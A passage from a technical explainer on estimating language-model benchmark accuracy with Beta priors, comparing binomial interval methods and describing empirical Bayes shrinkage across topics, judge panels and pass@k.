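For symmetric priors (a = b), these conditions reduce to a limit on the prior's strength k. With more than one graded answer, the prior lowers the worst-case error whenever k < n/(√n − 1), a limit of 4.6 for ten answers and 11.1 for 100. The limit is never below 4, so the uniform, Jeffreys' and Kerman's priors meet it at every sample size.

Lowering the worst-case error is harder with an asymmetric prior. Beta(8, 2), for example, does not lower it for any n. With ten answers, its largest error is at p = 0, where the estimate is always 0.4. With more data, the largest error moves away from p = 0 but stays above the raw proportion's. The raw proportion's error is largest at p = 0.5, so a prior can lower the worst case only if its error is smaller there, and Beta(8, 2) has a larger error at p = 0.5 once n is above 6.

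This result depends as much on the worst-case criterion as on the prior, because the criterion ignores the evaluator's background knowledge. If the evaluator has good reason to expect an accuracy near 0.8, the error at p = 0 matters little, and the table for ten answers shows how much Beta(8, 2) can reduce the error. Nguyen and colleagues also find that fitting both hyperparameters to the single score under study does not work, so their favourable results apply only to priors chosen in advance.

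### Other ways of measuring error

A miss of one percentage point gives the same squared error at every accuracy p. Someone who cares about the difference between 98% and 99% may want misses near 0% or 100% to count for more. One option is to divide the squared error by p(1 − p), so that a one-point miss at p = 0.99 counts about as much as a five-point miss at p = 0.5.

Under this loss the raw proportion has an average error of 1/n at every p. For the posterior mean, the average is

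n/(n + k)² + k²(m − p)²/[(n + k)²p(1 − p)]

The second term grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. With ten answers and a uniform prior, the average loss of the posterior mean is 0.19 at p = 0.95, 0.74 at p = 0.99 and 7.0 at p = 0.999, while that of the raw proportion stays at 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues show that the average loss of the posterior mean has no upper bound for any fixed positive a and b. Under this loss, the raw proportion is the minimax estimator.

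That isn't an argument against the uniform prior, because weighting errors by 1/[p(1 − p)] leaves the evaluator's beliefs unchanged but means that the posterior mean is no longer the best summary of them. The weighting has the same effect as multiplying the posterior density by that factor, which lowers each of its parameters by 1. For a uniform prior, the posterior Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) becomes Beta(s, n − s), whose mean is s/n. Kempthorne describes the raw proportion as the Bayes estimate for the uniform prior under this loss.

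Log loss leads to the opposite verdict. It suits forecasts, because it penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the true accuracy is p and the estimate is q, the expected extra penalty from using q instead of p is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If q = 1 and the system can make mistakes, the penalty is infinite. Hamura (2021), in *Bayesian Point Estimation and Predictive Density Estimation for the Binomial Distribution*, excludes the raw proportion under this loss because it can equal 0 or 1. With a Beta prior, the posterior mean is always strictly between 0 and 1, and it minimizes the expected log loss under the posterior. After ten correct answers out of ten, a wrong eleventh answer gives a log loss of 2.5 with the uniform prior and 3.1 with Jeffreys' prior (using natural logarithms).

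The extra penalty from a uniform prior is at most 1/n on average, whatever the true accuracy. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, review this bound and the smallest worst-case average penalty that any estimator can achieve, which is about 1/(2n) for large n. For a single graded answer, *An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014) derives the exact prior that minimizes this worst case, Beta(1/3, 1/3), which is also Kerman's neutral prior. Its largest average penalty is 0.22, compared with 0.29 for Jeffreys' prior and 0.41 for the uniform prior.

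An evaluator who knows that accuracy cannot exceed some limit can cut the Beta prior off at that limit. Hamura found that this does not always reduce the average log loss at every accuracy below the limit, and gives conditions under which it does.

The infinite penalty is a serious objection to the raw proportion in small samples but matters little in many larger ones. A system with p = 0.8 quite often gets a perfect score on five questions and almost never on 100, but the average penalty is infinite in both cases. Van der Hoeven and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what an estimator can guarantee with high probability. They prove that the raw proportion does well if neither right nor wrong answers are too rare. For a 95% guarantee with 1,000 graded answers, their proof requires right and wrong answers each to have a probability of at least 12%, though the constants in such proofs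 are usually conservative. The evaluator cannot check this condition directly, because it depends on the unknown p.

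## Uncertainty intervals from the Beta posterior

Eight correct answers out of ten give a posterior mean of 0.75 under the uniform prior. A credible interval shows whether other accuracies, such as 0.55 or 0.9, are also plausible, which the mean alone does not. The interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, usually 95%.

### Reading an interval from Beta quantiles

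The usual 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the posterior to the 97.5% quantile. For eight correct answers out of ten with a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(9, 3) and these quantiles are 0.482 and 0.940. Given the prior and the binomial model, the true accuracy lies between those limits with 95% probability.

Statistical software computes Beta quantiles directly. When both hyperparameters are whole numbers, the quantiles are also easy to check with the binomial distribution. Under Beta(9, 3), the probability that p is below x equals the chance that a system with accuracy x gets at least 9 of 11 answers right. That chance is 2.5% at x = 0.482, so 0.482 is the 2.5% quantile.

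A stronger prior usually gives a narrower interval. With Beta(8, 2), the same ten answers give an interval from 0.60 to 0.94, which is 34 points wide instead of 46. The narrower interval is an improvement only if the prior was a good one.

The textbook interval uses no prior. It takes the raw proportion and adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors:

s/n ± 1.96 × √[(s/n)(1 − s/n)/n]

The 95% interval given by the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors can fail when there are few answers. For eight correct out of ten, it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, above the maximum accuracy of 1. For ten out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1. An interval from the Beta posterior stays between 0 and 1 and has nonzero width. With a uniform prior, the posterior after ten out of ten is Beta(11, 1), and its central 95% interval runs from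 0.715 to 0.998.

That interval leaves out p = 1, where the posterior density is highest, because the method always cuts 2.5% of the posterior probability from each end. A highest-density interval, which keeps the most probable values, runs from 0.762 to 1. The one-sided bounds used for zero-failure tests also include p = 1.

### Posterior probability and coverage

A 95% credible interval contains p with 95% probability, given one particular set of graded answers. Coverage is the fraction of intervals that would contain a fixed p if many evaluators each graded a fresh sample and computed an interval from it. A 95% confidence interval is designed to have 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

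To compute coverage, we list the possible scores, check which ones give an interval containing p, and add up their probabilities. For p = 0.8 and ten answers, the intervals from a uniform prior contain 0.8 when the score is from 6 to 10, which happens 96.7% of the time. The textbook interval contains 0.8 when the score is from 5 to 9, which happens 88.6% of the time. Most of its misses come from perfect scores, which a system with an accuracy of 0.8 gets 11% of the time.

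Suppose we draw p from the prior and then grade ten answers. Whatever the score, the 95% credible interval contains p with 95% posterior probability, so it contains p in 95% of all such draws. Coverage at any single accuracy can be higher or lower. For the uniform prior, it is 91.4% at p = 0.95. At p = 0.999 it is zero, because even a perfect score gives an interval that ends at 0.998.

*Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* describes coverage as a performance measure that many Bayesians accept for their own intervals, although they need not care about it, since they condition on the answers they have. An evaluator who publishes hundreds of 95% intervals has a practical reason to want about 95% of them to contain the true accuracy.

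### Erratic coverage of the textbook interval

Statisticians have long known that the textbook interval does badly when the true accuracy p is near 0 or 1. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that it can also do badly at moderate accuracies and with large samples. With p = 0.5, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval is 95.1% for 17 answers, 90.4% for 18 and 91.9% for 40. With 100 answers, it is 95.2% at p = 0.106 and 91.1% at p = 0.107.

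The jumps occur because the number of correct answers is a whole number. For example, a score of 6 out of 100 gives an interval that ends at 0.1065. When p moves from 0.106 to 0.107, that score, which has a probability of about 4%, stops counting toward coverage.

Coverage jumps are larger for very accurate systems. For a system that makes one error per 200 answers on average, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 answers, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because, with 592 answers, a record with exactly one error gives an interval for the error rate that ends just short of the true 0.5%, and such a record has a 15% chance of occurring.

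Textbooks usually warn readers to check a condition first, such as that np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues collected such conditions from eleven popular texts and found them unreliable. An evaluator who doesn't know p cannot check the condition on np and n(1 − p), and meeting it does not guarantee good coverage. With 40 answers and p = 0.5, both products are 20, but coverage is 91.9%, as noted above.

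In "Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend two intervals for samples of up to 40: the Jeffreys interval, which takes its limits from the posterior under Jeffreys' prior, and the interval Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. They found the two similar enough to choose between by taste. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, because it performs about as well and is simpler to explain.

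### The Jeffreys interval near 0 and 1

The Jeffreys interval's coverage averages very close to 95% even in small samples, but it dips sharply near both ends of the scale. After no correct answers out of ten, the interval runs from 0 to 0.217. Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to exactly 0 in this case, and the upper limit to 1 after a perfect score, so that coverage does not fall to zero as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. A system with an accuracy of 0.22 gets all ten wrong 8% of the time, and the interval then misses the true accuracy. Coverage at that accuracy is only 87%. It is equally low at an accuracy of 0.78, which the interval misses after a perfect score.

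Their correction replaces the upper limit after zero correct answers with

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is the accuracy at which a score of zero has a 2.5% chance. For ten answers, this raises the limit from 0.217 to 0.308, and coverage at an accuracy of 0.22 rises to 95%. By symmetry, the lower limit after a perfect score drops from 0.783 to 0.692. They also extend the interval to 0 after a single correct answer, and to 1 after a single wrong one.

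The corrected interval is no longer a 95% credible interval. After no correct answers out of ten, it runs from 0 to 0.308 and holds 99.4% of the posterior probability under Jeffreys' prior. Brown and colleagues concede that they see no fundamental reason for this particular correction. It makes sense for an evaluator who wants reliable coverage, but one who trusts the prior doesn't need it.

### Shrinkage inside familiar intervals

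Wilson's interval comes from a small change to the textbook method. Instead of estimating the standard error once from s/n, it tests each candidate accuracy p with that candidate's own standard error, and keeps every p for which

|s/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits. Their midpoint is

(s + 1.92)/(n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is 1.96². This is the posterior mean under a Beta(1.92, 1.92) prior, with a prior mean of 1/2 and a strength of 3.84, almost twice that of the uniform prior. After eight correct answers out of ten, the midpoint is 0.717. An evaluator who reports a score of 80% with Wilson error bars is therefore already using shrinkage, which is why the bar extends 31 points below the score and only 14 above it.

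The strength of this prior is the square of the multiplier for the chosen confidence level, so it is 2.71 for a 90% interval and 6.63 for a 99% interval. The prior therefore does not represent anyone's beliefs about the system, because those should not depend on the confidence level.

Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a simpler version for teaching, which adds two correct and two wrong answers to the record and then applies the textbook formula. The general form adds 1.92 of each at the 95% level, which gives the same midpoint as Wilson's interval. The Agresti–Coull interval is never narrower than Wilson's, and it can extend past 1 after a perfect score.

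The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", takes a different approach. It keeps every p under which the observed score is not too extreme, meaning that a score at least as high and a score at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of confidence intervals, computes its limits as Beta quantiles:

lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1)

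upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s)

The lower limit corresponds to a Beta(0, 1) prior, which is concentrated near p = 0, and the upper limit to a Beta(1, 0) prior, which is concentrated near p = 1, so each prior pushes its limit outward. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, relates both limits to the uniform prior: it would give the same lower limit if one correct answer were removed from the record, and the same upper limit if one wrong answer were removed.

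Jeffreys' prior adds half a correct answer and half an incorrect one, so its limits always lie inside the Clopper–Pearson limits. Brown and colleagues argued that the Jeffreys limits approximate the "mid-P" limits, a less cautious version of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed score. Thulin points out that their derivation wrongly treats the inverse of a sum of functions as the sum of the inverses. The approximation is still usable, and for eight correct answers out of ten, the Jeffreys and mid-P limits agree to within 2 percentage points.

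The table compares the intervals for ten graded answers. The last three columns give exact coverage at three accuracies.

| 95% interval | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.55 to 1.05 | 1 to 1 | 89% | 89% | 40% |
| Uniform prior | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 0.998 | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Jeffreys, uncorrected | 0.50 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 1 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
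| Wilson | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1 | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.48 to 0.95 | 0.68 to 1.04 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 1 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Replacing the textbook interval matters far more than choosing among the other five.

### At least 95%, or 95% on average

Clopper–Pearson is the only interval in the table whose coverage never falls below 95%. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", but several statisticians who commented on their paper disagreed with the standard behind that remark. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that coverage above the stated level is preferable to coverage below it. They also pointed to exact intervals narrower than Clopper–Pearson. With 25 answers, these were on average at most 0.025 wider than the Jeffreys interval.

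The guarantee makes the interval only slightly wider in large samples. Thulin calculates that the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the Jeffreys, Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval by about 1/n on average, whatever the accuracy, or about 1 percentage point for 100 answers. To get an interval 5 points wide, an evaluator would need about 40 more graded answers with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys, which needs roughly 1,500 if the accuracy is near one half.

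Without the guarantee, coverage can fall below the nominal level. For 250 answers and accuracies between 1% and 99%, Thulin puts the lowest coverage at about 88% for the uncorrected Jeffreys interval, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. The Jeffreys interval's coverage is lowest at an accuracy of about 99%, which some systems have.

Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a stated 95% can only mean about 95%. They granted that the binomial model is sometimes an exception. It often isn't for graded answers, because related questions make the answers dependent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, none of the intervals that assume independence had the right coverage, including Clopper–Pearson. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee is worth having when the questions are a random sample and an interval that misses the true accuracy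 would have serious consequences. If the questions are not a random sample, the data can't support the guarantee.

### Simulated evaluations of language models

Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated language-model evaluations, because a real model's true accuracy is unknown. They drew 100 accuracies from a uniform distribution. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of independent right-or-wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 answers), which gave 80,000 simulated evaluations. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

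The textbook interval's coverage was too low at every sample size. With 100 answers, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the graded answers many times and measures how much the average varies, also did poorly. It shares the textbook interval's worst fault, which is that the interval has zero width when every answer is correct, because every resample is then all correct too. The uniform-prior credible interval and the Wilson interval both stayed close to the stated level, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide.

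Much of the textbook interval's shortfall in coverage comes from perfect and zero scores, which give it zero width. If accuracies are uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so 2/(n + 1) of the intervals have zero width. With three answers, half of them do, so coverage cannot exceed 50%. With 100 answers, about 2% do, which accounts for most of the gap between 92.5% and 95%. The gap would be smaller for systems that rarely get perfect scores and larger if most systems were nearly perfect.

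The design also favours the Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. When the two match, a credible interval's average coverage equals its stated level, so its good result was guaranteed, apart from simulation noise. Wilson's interval had no such guarantee, so its result is more informative.

To address this, they repeated the simulation with accuracies drawn from three other distributions, but kept the uniform prior for the intervals. Beta(10, 10) represents middling systems, Beta(100, 20) strong ones and Beta(20, 100) weak ones. The credible intervals were now too wide, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of answers grew. Fixing the accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 gave similar results.

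The intervals are wider than necessary because the uniform prior doesn't reflect how closely the accuracies cluster. Under Beta(100, 20), nearly all accuracies lie between 0.76 and 0.90. An evaluator who knew this would report an interval about 13 points wide after eight correct answers out of ten, whereas the uniform prior gives one 46 points wide. The wider interval still seldom misses the true accuracy.

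All three tests use a weak prior and accuracies that cluster together. A strong prior centred far from the true accuracy does much more harm. With a Beta(8, 2) prior and ten graded answers, the 95% credible interval contains the true accuracy in 99% of samples when that accuracy is 0.8, but in none when it is 0.2, because the interval's lower limit is 0.203 even if all ten answers are wrong. Malay Ghosh, another commentator on Brown and colleagues' paper, wondered whether any Beta prior that shrinks the raw proportion would centre an interval suitably. This example suggests that in small samples it will do so only if the prior is weak or its mean is reasonably close to the true accuracy.

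## Taking the prior from other systems or topics

A default prior is only a guess about how widely accuracy varies among systems or topics of the same kind. An evaluator who already has scores for many of them can measure this variation and fit a and b to those scores, a method called empirical Bayes. Each system's or topic's estimate is still the posterior mean, (s + a)/(n + a + b), but a and b now come from the scores of the whole group.

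### Fitting a and b to many scores

Suppose each topic's true accuracy is drawn from the same Beta(a, b) distribution, and a grader then marks n answers on that topic. Averaging the binomial probability over the Beta distribution gives the beta-binomial distribution of the number correct:

P(s) = C(n, s) × B(s + a, n − s + b)/B(a, b)

Here B(x, y) is the Beta function, the area under p^(x − 1) × (1 − p)^(y − 1) between 0 and 1. The average score is nm, the same as if every topic had accuracy m, but the scores are more spread out. The variance of the raw proportion is

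m(1 − m)/n × [1 + (n − 1)/(k + 1)]

The part before the brackets is the noise we would see if every topic had accuracy m. The factor in brackets accounts for the real differences between topics, which are large when k is small. With one graded answer per topic, the factor is 1 whatever k is, so those scores contain no information about k.

The method of moments picks the m and k that match the average and the spread of the observed scores. For G topics with N graded answers in total, m is the overall share correct. The spread, S, is the sum over topics of n × (s/n − m)². Then

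1/(k + 1) = [S/(m(1 − m)) − (G − 1)]/[N − (sum of n²)/N − (G − 1)]

The numerator compares the observed spread with G − 1, its expected value if all topics were equally hard.

In a made-up example, a mathematics test has 100 graded answers on six topics, and 70 of the answers are correct. The spread is S = 3.45, so the numerator is 3.45/0.21 − 5 = 11.4. The squares of the topic sizes add up to 2,550, so the denominator is 100 − 25.5 − 5 = 69.5. This gives 1/(k + 1) = 0.164 and a prior strength of 5.1, with a = 3.6 and b = 1.5.

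The other common method is to choose the a and b that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the product of the topics' beta-binomial probabilities. There is no formula for the maximum, so a computer searches for it. For these scores the result is a = 5.5 and b = 2.9, which gives a mean of 0.65 and a strength of 8.4.

| Topic | Correct | Raw proportion | Estimate (moments) | Estimate (marginal likelihood) |
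|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 34 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Probability | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Geometry | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Number theory | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Trigonometry | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Topology | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The estimates for algebra hardly change, because its 40 answers outweigh either prior. The estimates for trigonometry and topology change a lot. The two fits have different means because the moment fit weights every answer equally, whereas the marginal-likelihood fit gives more weight to each answer from a small topic.

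Six topics are too few to determine k well. The observed scores are about three-quarters as probable under the moment fit as under the best fit, so they are only weak evidence for a strength of 8.4 over 5.1. Even under an infinitely strong prior, which treats all six topics as equally hard, the scores are about one-sixth as probable as under the best fit. If the scores had been slightly less spread out, the numerator of the moment formula could have been zero or negative. The usual response in that case is to set k to infinity and give every topic the overall average.

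Empirical Bayes treats the fitted a and b as known, so its credible intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few topics. A hierarchical Bayesian model instead puts a prior on a and b and averages the estimates over the values that fit the scores reasonably well. This takes more computation, and the choice of prior matters most when there are few topics.

### The baseball study

The classic demonstration of empirical Bayes uses batting averages, the share of a player's at-bats that produce a hit. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used only those results to predict each player's average over the rest of the season, usually several hundred more at-bats.

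They used a normal approximation instead of a Beta prior. They converted each batting average y to √45 × arcsin(2y − 1), which makes the variance of the sampling noise close to 1 for every player, and assumed that true abilities followed a bell curve on that scale. This version of the method needs equal sample sizes, which is why every player had 45 at-bats.

The fit moved each score 79% of the way toward the group's average. Early averages between .156 and .400 became predictions between .239 and .290. On the transformed scale, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01. The prediction was more accurate than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that such methods would save no more than 10% in practice.

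Most of this gain came from knowing the group's average. On the ordinary scale, the total squared error was 0.075 for the raw averages and 0.022 for the shrunken ones. Predicting the overall average of .265 for everyone would have given 0.024. The early scores varied only about 12% more than chance alone would produce, so they were weak evidence of who was better or how strong the prior should be. Efron and Morris's weights correspond to a k of about 170 at-bats, but fitting a Beta prior to the same scores by matching moments gives about 370.

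Efron and Morris included an exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, as a hard case. He had hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats. Shrinkage lowered the prediction to .290, and he went on to hit .346. The shrunken estimate was therefore too low by .056, about as large an error as that of the raw average, which was too high by .054.

They tried to fix this by capping how far any estimate could move from the raw score. A loose cap raised Clemente's prediction to .334 and slightly reduced the total error. But it lowered the prediction for Thurman Munson from .244 to .233, and Munson, who had started at .178, went on to hit .316. A cap treats all extreme scores alike, so it doesn't distinguish a great hitter from an average one having a bad month. The method didn't use Clemente's earlier seasons, which could have shown that he was a great hitter.

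Another of their examples, the rate of toxoplasmosis (a parasitic infection) in 36 cities in El Salvador, has unequal sample sizes. One city's rate was 29% above expectation with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the method reduced the excess to 3.5%. Another city's rate was 21% above expectation with a standard deviation of only 4 points, and the method reduced the excess only to 19%. A fitted Beta prior likewise shrinks the estimates for small topics more than those for large ones.

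### Why one score cannot supply its own prior

Nguyen and colleagues prove that fitting a and b to a single score, such as 8 out of 10, gives an accuracy estimate equal to the raw proportion.

Apart from the factor C(n, s), the beta-binomial probability of the score is the average of p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s) over the prior. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, which occurs here at p = s/n. No Beta prior reaches this maximum, because each spreads its probability over a range of accuracies, but a prior gets arbitrarily close as its mean approaches s/n and its strength grows without limit. The best-fitting prior is therefore infinitely strong and centred on s/n, so the posterior mean is also s/n. If every answer is correct, the average can also approach its maximum with a finite a, as b shrinks to zero, and the posterior mean again approaches s/n.

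The method of moments also fails, because its equations have the solution a = −s and k = −n, an impossible prior that exactly cancels the data. Fixing the prior mean at 1/2 leaves only k to estimate, but this does not always solve the problem, because after a single graded answer, every value of k makes that answer equally likely.

A prior needs information from outside the score, such as from other topics, other systems or an expert. Splitting the same ten answers into batches does not provide any, because batches from one question pool differ only by noise.

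### Accuracy by topic

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested empirical Bayes on four small, now superseded language models, including Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B. They used 12 multiple-choice datasets, divided by topic or task, or into clusters of similar questions. In each of 1,000 runs, they sampled questions from each dataset, estimated every model's accuracy on every topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset.

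Their method shrinks each raw score toward a prediction for that particular topic instead of a common mean. The prediction comes from a regression on the model's identity, its confidence scores and the text of the topic. If V is the sampling variance of the raw score and A is the estimated variance of true accuracies around the predictions, then

estimate = [A/(A + V)] × raw score + [V/(A + V)] × prediction

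This closely resembles the Beta calculation. If we put in the average sampling variance and the variance of p under a Beta prior, the weight on the prediction becomes k/(n + k). The Beta version handles perfect scores better, because V is zero when calculated from a raw proportion of 1, and the formula above then leaves the score unchanged.

Averaged over topics of all sizes, the squared error was 30% lower than for raw scores and 20% lower than for the regression alone. The estimates stayed close to the regression for topics with 15 questions or fewer, where it was usually more accurate than the raw score, and close to the raw score for larger topics. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than those for raw scores, and most had coverage of at least 90%, so some of the narrowing reduced coverage.

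However, the method raised the mean squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016 on text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench collection, where the raw scores were already precise. When Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of inputs from the regression, they found that the model's identity and its confidence scores mattered most, while the topic's text added little. The method was therefore mainly borrowing information from the same model's results on other topics.

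A system's own confidence can also supply a prior before anyone grades an answer. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) combined such priors with a rule for choosing which answers to label next, and reported that this cut the typical error by a factor of two or more with about two labels per group. The priors helped even though most of the classifiers' confidence scores were miscalibrated.

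Topic estimates can also guide training. In *DIAG*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) write new mathematics problems for a model to practise on, favouring topics where the model's repeated attempts at a question include both right and wrong answers. They estimate how often this happens in each topic with (s + mk)/(n + k), where m is the rate over all topics. Without shrinkage, one or two questions that happened to get mixed answers could send much of the practice to a single topic.

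### An older version as the prior

When a developer updates a model, results from the previous version can supply a prior. Hariri and colleagues simulated such updates with eight artificial models answering 30 questions. Each model had its own probability of success on each question. For each update, they slightly shifted the distribution these probabilities came from and drew new ones. The true ranking of the eight models changed in about 86% of the 50,000 simulated sets of updates.

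They added the old model's results on each question to a uniform prior, so each earlier trial counted as much as a new one. They then measured how well the estimated ranking of the updated models agreed with the true ranking. One, two or four earlier trials per question improved the agreement when there were few new trials, but after about five new trials the uniform prior did just as well. With eight or sixteen, the ranking was better at first but became worse than under the uniform prior as new trials accumulated.

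The old data had too much weight. With sixteen earlier trials and eight new ones, two-thirds of the evidence came from the model before the update. The exact numbers aren't a guide to real models, because the simulation drew each question's difficulty afresh for the updated model, whereas many of the same questions would probably stay hard after a real update. Earlier results might then be more useful than they were in the simulation. A good ranking also does not guarantee accurate estimates.

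### Panels of AI judges

In *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate prior to panels of language models that grade answers by majority vote. Their method, BetaConform, uses a few human-labelled examples to estimate how often the majority is wrong.

Qu and colleagues found that the majority's error rate stayed about the same as they added judges. If the judges' errors were independent and equally likely on every item, the number of correct judges would follow a binomial distribution, and adding judges with better-than-even accuracy would keep reducing that error rate. But on most items, nearly all the judges were right or nearly all were wrong, so Qu and colleagues modeled the number of correct judges with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy items and one for hard ones.

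When only ten labelled examples were available, the fitted hyperparameters were averaged with those from other datasets, with more weight given to larger datasets and to those with similar text. The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual error rates over 11 datasets, in percentage points.

| Judge model | Ten examples only | With other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.8 | 11.1 |
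| Qwen-2.5-72B | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| InternLM-2.5-20B | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The 3.37-point gap highlighted in the abstract is the best single result, for Llama on one dataset. The borrowed information increased the gap in 17 of the 55 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-3.5 on a test of hallucination in dialogue, the gap rose from 16.6 to 23.8 points. Two datasets can contain similar text and still differ in how hard they are to judge, so text similarity is at best a rough guide to how much to borrow.

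### Success in several attempts

For tasks such as programming, evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Since k already stands for prior strength here, let r be the number of attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^r.

The standard unbiased estimate from n graded attempts, s of them correct, is

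1 − C(n − s, r)/C(n, r)

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible sets of r attempts that contain at least one success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the formula is undefined when the number of attempts, n, is smaller than r, so estimating success in 100 attempts takes at least 100 attempts at every task. Hariri and colleagues also criticise pass@k for its high variance and for lacking a simple formula for its uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) has since derived the variance of the estimate for a finite number of attempts.

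A Beta prior lets us estimate the chance of at least one success in r attempts, for any r, by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^r over the posterior. But the estimate may depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose a system fails all ten graded attempts at a task. The estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 90% with the uniform prior and 70% with Jeffreys' prior. If results on similar tasks suggest Beta(0.1, 1.9), which has a mean of 5%, the chance is only 20%. The estimates differ so much because we cannot tell from ten failures whether the task is impossible for the system or one it solves 2% of the time, in which case it would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

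The average success rate over a set of tasks is not enough to calculate pass@k either. If a system solves half the tasks with probability 0.2 per attempt and can never solve the others, its average is 0.1. Applying the formula to that average gives a 65% chance of success within ten attempts, but the correct figure is 45%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend a hierarchical model for pass@k on a dataset, although a simple Beta posterior is enough for a single question.

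Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues took this approach in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (2026). They fitted a prior to the success probabilities of all the tasks in a set, updated it for each task, and averaged the predicted chances of success. They tested the method on three programming benchmarks. Adding a point mass at p = 0, which allows for tasks the system can never solve, was particularly informative in a setting where many tasks had success rates near zero.

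### When the groups are not alike

All these methods assume that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect one group to do better than another. The groups' true accuracies may still differ. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, write that for groups of patients in a clinical trial, the groups' labels should give no information about which effects are likely to be large. Clemente's reputation broke this condition, and so would the names "addition" and "topology" in a list of mathematics topics.

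In Wolbers and colleagues' simulations, shrinkage had a lower mean squared error than separate estimates in every scenario. Models that pooled patient groups of very different kinds, such as sex and region, tended to have the lowest error, but they had slightly more bias and worse coverage. Pooling more widely gives more data for estimating the prior but makes exchangeability less plausible.

A dispute over American hospital ratings shows how taking a prior from other systems can go wrong. The public insurer Medicare's website, Hospital Compare, reported each hospital's death rate within 30 days of a heart attack. Its model adjusted for patients' risk and pulled each hospital's effect toward a national mean. The model used a normal prior on the log-odds instead of a Beta prior, but it still moved small hospitals the most, just as a Beta prior does with topics that have few graded answers.

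Small hospitals also tend to have higher death rates. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), in *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions*, found that hospitals with higher patient volume had lower mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined Hospital Compare's model with data on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals, and adding volume to it improved its predictions.

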